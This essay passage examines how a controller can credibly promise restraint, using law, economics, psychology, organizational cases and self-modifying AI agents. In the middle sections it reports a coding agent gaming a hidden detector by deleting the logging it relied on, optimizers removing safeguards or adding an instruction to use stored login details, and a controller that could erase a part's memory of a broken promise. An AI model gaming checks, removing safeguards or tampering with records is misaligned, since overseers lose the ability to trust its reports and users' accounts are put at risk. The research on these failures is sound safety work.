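Courts tested an entrenched law in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan*. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales passed a law that prevented it from abolishing its upper house without a referendum. The law also required a referendum for its own repeal, because otherwise a later parliament could have repealed it and then abolished the house. The following year, under a new government, both houses passed bills to repeal the law and abolish the upper house without a referendum. Members of the upper house sued. The High Court of Australia ruled in their favour in 1931, and the Privy Council in London upheld the decision in 1932.

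The promise held because a higher legislature had made it binding. A British statute of 1865 allowed colonial parliaments to change their own constitutions, but only in the "manner and form" that existing law required, and New South Wales had no power to repeal that statute. The British Parliament had no higher legislature to bind it in this way. In 1961 the government of New South Wales asked voters whether to abolish the upper house, and they voted no.

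### Programs that edit themselves

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because it is too hard to prove that a change to a real program will be beneficial. But researchers have built programs inspired by it, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, includes several. These programs give some evidence of what a fixed boundary has to contain.

#### A check and its evidence

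Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proofs with tests. Their system started with one coding agent built on a fixed language model. The agent rewrote its own Python code, and the system tested each new version on programming problems. It kept the working versions in an archive and chose the parents of later versions from it. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. The agents could not change how the system kept its archive or chose parents.

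In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when it had not. They wrote a detector for these false claims and hid its code from the agents. One agent still got a perfect score without fixing the fault, by removing the logging that the detector relied on, although the instructions said to leave the logging alone. Another agent partly fixed the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating.

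The agent could still change the evidence the detector used, even though the detector itself was out of its reach. This is a single case, though Zhang and colleagues report that such cheating was more common when they did not hide the detector. They suggest that future systems might include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

A research agent called the *Infinity Machine* (2026) can edit much of its own code, but a fixed kernel grades its work in a separate environment without relying on the agent's report of what it ran. The kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the kernel's files. If a self-modification improves the score by a suspiciously large amount, the kernel sets it aside for review.

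Even researchers who want agents to change as much of themselves as possible have kept the evaluation method fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own self-improvement procedure, but in the main experiments the agents could not change how the system evaluated them or chose which ones to develop further. This made the experiments safer and more stable, but it also limited how far the agents could improve their own search. The paper also reports preliminary attempts to let agents change the selection method.

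#### Fixed words, changed behaviour

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents that edit the written instructions around a fixed language model and keep an edit if it improves their test results. In one environment, four overlapping safeguards discouraged the agent from using another person's login details. As long as one safeguard worked, deleting another did no visible harm, so the tests often allowed the deletion. When the only requirement was to solve more tasks, five of six runs ended without adequate protection. The researchers planted most of the deletions themselves, so the study measures what such tests let through, not how often agents would try to remove safeguards on their own.

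One remedy was to restore the safety text after every edit. In four runs, a language model could freely rewrite the rest of the instructions. The safety text survived, and the final agents did no harm when run with the original model. But one of them had gained a new tip, outside the protected text, that advised against extra account checks.

So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing program for improving instructions, three times. It kept every safety rule word for word, but in two of the runs it added an instruction elsewhere that told the agent to log in with whatever details it had stored. The original model still obeyed the safety rules. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, the two altered agents misused login details in 2 of 40 and 5 of 40 trials, compared with none of 80 for the starting version. The numbers are small, but the misuse came from an added instruction that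 no rule about the safeguards would have covered.

Freezing a small part of the architecture can be enough if it is the right part. In a second environment, where agents deleted old files and similar entries, one safeguard required them to ask the owner first. Freezing only this rule kept all six runs protected, even though the agents lost other safeguards. The freeze reduced their success on ordinary tasks by 5 percentage points.

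#### Restoring a self-description

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether undoing a change to an agent's instructions also undoes its effect on behaviour. The agent began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for short, decisive answers, then had the agent talk to users who asked for speed and confidence. The agent could store memories of these conversations. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place.

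A second language model scored the agent's answers to five difficult workplace questions, such as whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a customer's system. Both scores ran from 1 to 7.

| Self-description and memory | Decisive style | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
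| Careful again, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit had raised the decisiveness score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after Tallam restored the description. Tallam calls this fraction, 0.68, the hysteresis ratio.

Tallam describes the result as preliminary because it comes from one family of models and five hand-written tasks. A more serious problem is that no version of the agent kept the careful description throughout while storing memories of the same conversations. The users had asked the agent to remember that they preferred speed, so the restored agent may have been doing what they wanted. The experiment shows that memories can outweigh a restored description, but not how much of the effect came from editing the description.

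Freezing the sentence "accept every project" in a controller's instructions could fail in the same way if the controller can still write memories that favour rejection. The boundary has to enclose whatever finally decides the outcome. In the numerical example, a single step decides whether a project goes ahead, so a small piece of fixed code could control it. No single step determines how careful a language model is, so protecting that trait would require a boundary around its memory, its other instructions and the model itself.

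## Can a record of restraint make the promise believable?

A boss can take back decisions she has delegated, so Baker and colleagues describe decision rights inside a firm as "loaned, not owned". Yet many bosses leave delegated decisions alone for years. Economists usually explain this by a relational contract, which is a promise that someone keeps because she would lose more in future dealings by breaking it than she would gain now.

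Under a relational contract, the boss accepts a bad project when it arrives because accepting is her best option at that moment. The contract therefore doesn't require a mechanism that prevents her from rejecting the project, or an unusual theory of rationality.

### How patient the boss has to be

In the original example, the boss and her subordinate met only once. Suppose they play the same game repeatedly, and she promises to accept every project he finds. He believes her until she rejects one, and then never believes her again.

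The joint surplus is 0.375 per round while he trusts her and 0.1875 after she breaks her promise, so trust is worth 0.1875 per round. She needs a share of this gain, so suppose he accepts a salary low enough that she receives all of it.

When a bad project arrives, rejecting it saves her 0.5 now but loses her 0.1875 in every later round. Let r be her discount rate per round, so that a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 1/(1 + r) today. Her later losses then add up to

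0.1875/(1 + r) + 0.1875/(1 + r)² + … = 0.1875/r.

She keeps her promise if this total is more than 0.5. That requires 0.1875 to exceed 0.5r, so r must be below 0.375. The general condition in Baker and colleagues' model has the same form: the gain in surplus from delegation must exceed the discount rate times the loss on a bad project.

This doesn't take much patience. At a discount rate of 0.375, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth only about 0.73 today, and few bosses are that impatient from one month to the next. A boss who doesn't discount at all, but knows the relationship will end, needs only three more rounds on average.

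The condition is harder to meet if she gets less of the gain. If the lower salary saves her only 0.1 per round, r has to be below 0.2. It also depends on how long the subordinate withdraws his trust. If he does so for only two rounds, she loses at most 0.375, so even a perfectly patient boss will reject the bad project. Three rounds are enough if r is below about 0.06.

A relational contract can also allow exceptions, which lets a patient boss credibly promise selective intervention. In the version with rare disasters, one find in a hundred is a disaster that loses the boss 10 if she accepts it. A promise to accept everything would raise the surplus by 0.14 per round, so she would accept a disaster only if r were below 0.014. But if the two agree that she may reject disasters, the gain is about 0.184 per round and the largest loss she must accept is 0.5, so she would keep the promise for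 r up to about 0.37.

The subordinate has to notice if the boss abuses the exception for disasters. He may be unable to tell whether any single project was a disaster, but a long record helps. Out of a hundred projects he finds, an honest boss will reject about one, while a boss who rejects every losing project will reject about fifty. A boss who cheats only occasionally is much harder to catch.

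### A boss who knows less

Baker and colleagues also consider a boss who doesn't know what a project is worth to her when she decides whether to accept it. The average project is worth 0.25 to her, so she accepts every project even without a promise to do so. A controller that has committed itself to forget this kind of information is in the same position.

Now suppose she receives full information. If r is below 0.375, she can promise to accept everything and keep her word. If r is higher, she will reject the bad projects, and the subordinate will search less because he expects this. Both can end up worse off. For example, if he had been accepting a salary 0.1 lower in return for his freedom, her payoff falls from 0.225 to 0.125 and his from 0.15 to 0.0625. With full information, she gains from each rejection taken alone, but she isn't patient enough to give up those gains and keep her promise.

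The effect is larger in the variant where the boss loses 1.2 on a bad project. An uninformed boss loses 0.1 on the average project, so without trust she would reject everything and the surplus would be zero. Trust raises the surplus to 0.2, and the temptation is only 0.1 per project, so the promise holds for any r below 2. An informed boss faces a temptation of 1.2. She also has less to lose from a breach, because rejecting only the bad projects yields a surplus of 0.1875 even without trust. Her promise holds only if r is below about 0.01.

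### Erasing the record

The repeated model assumes that the subordinate remembers what happened. A controller may be able to edit a part's memory, which a boss can't do to a person. Applying the model to such a controller is an extrapolation, but it changes only one number.

Suppose the controller rejects a bad project and then deletes the part's memory of the rejection. The part goes on trusting the controller, so the controller's future payoffs are the same as if it had kept its promise. The condition becomes 0 > 0.5r, which fails at every positive discount rate, however patient the controller is.

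A part that can foresee this will not trust the controller and will search at 0.25 from the first round. One that can't may do worse, because it will keep searching at 0.5 while the controller rejects half of what it finds, and the effort will cancel out its gains.

Instead of editing individual memories, the controller could restore the part from a copy made before the breach, replace it with a new one, or rewrite it to be more forgiving. If the method it chooses uses up resources worth more than 0.5 to the controller, the promise can still hold. If the method uses up only 0.3, the controller gains a net 0.2 by breaking the promise.

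#### Gaps in the record

Deleting part of a record may itself leave evidence. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a long-lived player, such as a seller, who can easily delete actions from the record his customers see. Honest sellers always behave well, while opportunists do so only when it benefits them. An opportunist who cheats and deletes the evidence ends up with a shorter record than an honest seller. A patient opportunist therefore behaves well for a while, because a longer record makes him look more honest.

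A record of restraint can make the promise believable only up to a point. An opportunist gives something up each time he behaves well, so restraint is worthwhile to him only if it adds at least that much to the value of his record. Each good act adds less as the record grows, and eventually another one isn't worth the sacrifice.

A part could use the same idea by comparing the number of decisions in the record with the number of searches it has made. If it has found 200 projects and the record shows only 180 decisions, 20 are missing. But a controller that can add to the record as well as delete from it can fill the gap with invented acceptances, or change the part's count of its own searches.

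#### Records kept elsewhere

Other parts of the agent could keep copies of the record. Suppose ten parts, including the first, are in the same position, and all of them stop trusting the controller when it breaks a promise to any of them. If the controller wipes one part's memory, nine still remember. The controller would then lose 9 × 0.1875 = 1.6875 per round, so it would keep its promise for any r below about 3.4. However, if it can wipe one part's memory, it can probably wipe all ten, perhaps with a single command.

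A record held by an outsider is safer, provided the controller can't alter it, keep breaches out of it, or change what the part reads from it. The protection doesn't have to be perfect. If the controller has an 80% chance of hiding any breach, it expects to lose only a fifth as much by breaking its word, and the promise holds for r below 0.075 instead of 0.375, so a patient controller could still be trustworthy. An outside record restores the relational contract, but like a fixed boundary, it relies on something the controller can't rewrite.

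Self-modification can also make an accurate record less informative. A part might treat a long record of restraint as evidence of the controller's character, but if the controller has since rewritten itself, that evidence is about a version that no longer exists. The repeated model avoids this problem because it requires only that the current version would lose more from a breach than it would gain, which the part can work out without knowing the controller's history. But the part must know how patient the current version is, and a rewrite could change that too.

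### Personal rules

A person can also have a reputation with himself. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people resist temptation by adopting personal rules, such as never drinking on weekdays. They treat each choice as a precedent, so one lapse puts the whole series at risk.

Suppose a man values an evening's drinking at 6 and a clear head the next morning at 10, but divides the value of anything by one plus the number of days he has to wait for it. In the evening, the clear head is worth only 5 to him, so he drinks. If he instead sees tonight's choice as deciding the next ten evenings, the drinks are worth about 17.6 in total and the clear heads about 20.2, so he stays sober. This works, even though nothing forces him to abstain tomorrow, because he expects to do tomorrow what he does tonight.

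In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) developed a formal theory of why a lapse should matter so much. People remember what they did better than they remember how strong the temptation was or why they gave in, so they judge their willpower by their past actions, as an outsider would. A lapse is evidence that their will is weak, and if they believe this, they have less reason to resist next time.

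The theory also predicts that people will have less self-control if someone else has constrained them in the past. This makes sense if people judge themselves by their actions, because a man who stayed sober in a locked clinic has learned little about his willpower. Similarly, if a lock has always prevented a controller from rejecting projects, its perfect record is no evidence of what it will do when the lock comes off.

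People can tamper with this kind of record too, by telling themselves that a lapse didn't count because it was a special occasion. *Willpower and Personal Rules* finds that such self-serving distortions of memory limit how much self-control people can have. It also explains why some people adopt rules so rigid that they become workaholics or misers, who keep their rules even when breaking them would do them good.

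A self-modifying agent might be better or worse than a person at using a record of restraint to make its promise believable. It could delete a lapse from the record completely, whereas people can usually only make excuses for theirs. But it could also keep an exact log of its reasons. It could then look up why it gave in, and would have less need to treat the lapse as evidence about itself.

### When controllers can overrule

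Real organizations provide some evidence about what happens when a boss keeps the power to intervene, though none of it tests the repeated model directly.

#### Oticon

The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon reorganized its headquarters in 1991 to work more like a market. Its chief executive, Lars Kolind, abolished departments and most job titles, and called the result the "spaghetti organization". Any employee could propose a project and choose which projects to join. A committee that included Kolind had to approve each project and was supposed to review it every three months.

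The committee also frequently stopped approved projects or moved people off them when its priorities changed, as Foss (2001) recounts in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*. Frustration grew until 1995, when employees aired their complaints at a meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!" They objected that management interrupted projects in seemingly arbitrary ways, and that the company was better at starting projects than at finishing them. The following year, Oticon began to return to a more conventional structure. The new managers started fewer projects proposed by employees and examined proposals more carefully, but their explicit policy was to stick to whatever they approved.

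Foss concludes that intervention was probably the main reason for the retreat. He considers other explanations, including that rival teams kept knowledge to themselves and that employees joined more projects than they had time for. He thinks simpler reforms could have solved the problem of overcommitted employees. However, he relied mostly on other people's accounts and two interviews, and he set out to develop one interpretation of the case. Oticon also did well commercially during the experiment. It halved its development time and launched 15 new products by 1993, and its profit margin rose from 1.8% in 1991 to 17.9% in 1994.

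The case is not quite an example of a broken promise, either. Employees seem to have taken Kolind's talk of free markets and delegation as a promise that management would stay out of projects, but according to Foss, he and the committee never made that commitment and apparently saw no reason to.

The later policy is closer to a relational contract, though the careful vetting may have helped in a different way from the promise. Suppose vetting cut the share of bad projects in the numerical example from 50% to 10%. The subordinate would then search at 0.45 even without trust, close to the 0.5 he would choose with it. Trust would add only 0.0675 per round, so the promise would hold only if r were below 0.135. Vetting would therefore make the promise harder to keep but a broken promise much less harmful.

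#### Reluctance to give up control

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment on delegation. In each round, a principal and an agent chose one of 36 cards, most of which paid nothing. One card was best for the principal and another was best for the agent, and each could pay for a chance of learning where the cards were. The principal began with the right to choose and could give it to the agent, but could not then take it back.

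In two of the four main versions, the agent's favourite card paid the principal 35 points, almost as much as the 40 she got from her own favourite. If both players had maximized their expected earnings, she would always have given up control, because the agent would then have searched harder. Principals gave up control only 35.5% of the time in one version and 42.7% in the other, although those who did earned about 30% and 45% more. Experience didn't remove this reluctance, since in a longer version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for giving up control, the rate in the last 25 rounds was still only 56.5%.

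Principals seem to have disliked being overruled. They were less likely to delegate control in the round after an agent overruled them. In a version where the principal could not search after delegating, and so never learned whether she had missed a better option, 67.1% delegated. In a comparable version where the agent could overrule her, 41.3% did, even though delegating paid better there. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people want to avoid regret.

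Losing control also discouraged many subordinates more than the incentives could explain. Depending on the version, agents chose to make no effort in 28.5% to 50.3% of their decisions as subordinates, even though a 5% chance of finding the cards cost only 0.06 points.

The experiment can't show whether people believe a promise of restraint, because the transfer of control was binding and participants met a randomly chosen partner in each round. But it does suggest that the repeated model leaves out two reactions: a boss may dislike accepting a bad project beyond the loss itself, and subordinates may stop searching once they lose trust. Suppose accepting a bad project felt 0.2 worse to the boss than the loss alone. Her temptation to break the promise would then be 0.7. She would also expect the same feeling in a quarter of later rounds if she kept her promise, which would lower the value of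 trust from 0.1875 to 0.1375 per round. The promise would hold only if r were below about 0.2. If instead a third of subordinates stopped searching once they lost trust, the average surplus after a breach would fall to 0.125. Trust would then be worth 0.25 per round, and the promise would hold for r up to 0.5. An artificial controller or part would have these reactions only if its designers or its training had produced them.

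### When involvement helps

The survey of 528 subunits in a European financial firm seems to suggest the opposite, since subunits carried out strategy better where they agreed that headquarters intervened often. The published paper, *Functional Strategy Implementation in Multi-Unit Organizations* (2025), calls this shared perception an "intervention frequency climate". The finding is compatible with the repeated model, in which the damage comes from breaking a promise, because a headquarters that intervenes often and openly hasn't promised restraint.

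The study provides little evidence about Williamson's claim either. He compared a supplier inside a firm with the same supplier as an independent business, but all 528 subunits in the study were already under one headquarters. The study also measured how often people thought headquarters intervened, not whether it intervened only when this produced a net gain.

#### Overrides that motivate

*Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) explains how a boss can motivate people by overruling them. Its main example is Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. The designers often said his involvement motivated them. He shared their taste and could spot flaws they had missed, so they could expect their work to end up in a good product.

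In their model, the agent looks for an idea and the principal then investigates how good it is for each of them. What matters is how the agent feels about the ideas that an informed principal would reject. Orzach and Quist measure this by

α = (agent's expected payoff from ideas the principal would reject) ÷ (agent's expected payoff from ideas he would reject himself).

Both payoffs count the rejected ideas as if someone had carried them out. The denominator is negative because the agent rejects only ideas that would hurt him. If α is positive, the principal's rejections protect him on balance, and he works harder when she investigates more. If α is negative, her rejections mostly block ideas he would have liked, and he works less when she investigates more. α can be at most 1, when her decisions are as good for him as his own would be.

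Suppose we change the numerical example so that a bad project costs the subordinate 0.5 as well as the boss, and only the boss can recognize one. If she accepts everything, an average find is worth 0.25 to him and he searches at 0.125. If she rejects the bad projects, an average find is worth 0.5 and he searches at 0.25. Here α is 1, and her overrides double his effort. A planner might similarly work harder if the controller rejected only plans that would have failed by the planner's own standards. In the original example, by contrast, every project the boss rejects would have been good for the subordinate.

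However, even a well-meaning headquarters can intervene too much. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Asmussen, Foss and Nell, 2013) models a headquarters that is fully informed and wants only what is best for the whole firm. This headquarters still does best to pass up some useful interventions, because they would discourage the subunits too much. Fair procedures, such as consulting subunits and letting them challenge decisions, can reduce the damage. But they also lead people to expect fairness, which can backfire when headquarters must act before it can consult anyone.

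#### A reputation for intervening

Sometimes the controller needs a reputation for intervening. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models a government that relies on a local leader to prevent riots or other disturbances. The government can't see how hard he tries, so after a large disturbance it can't tell whether he was negligent or unlucky. It can punish him by sending in troops, but doing so also hurts the government.

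If the government could commit in advance, it would threaten to intervene permanently, because that threat gives the leader the strongest reason to make an effort. Without commitment, its best option is to intervene repeatedly but temporarily. It is willing to accept the losses from intervening only because the leader will cooperate again afterwards, and because he would stop making an effort if it ever failed to punish a large disturbance. A harsher intervention is worthwhile only if cooperation resumes sooner.

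This threat depends on memory in the same way that a promise of restraint does. If a controller could make a part forget that the controller had failed to carry out a punishment, it would have no reason to carry out one that also harmed its own interests. A part that knew this would not take the threat seriously.
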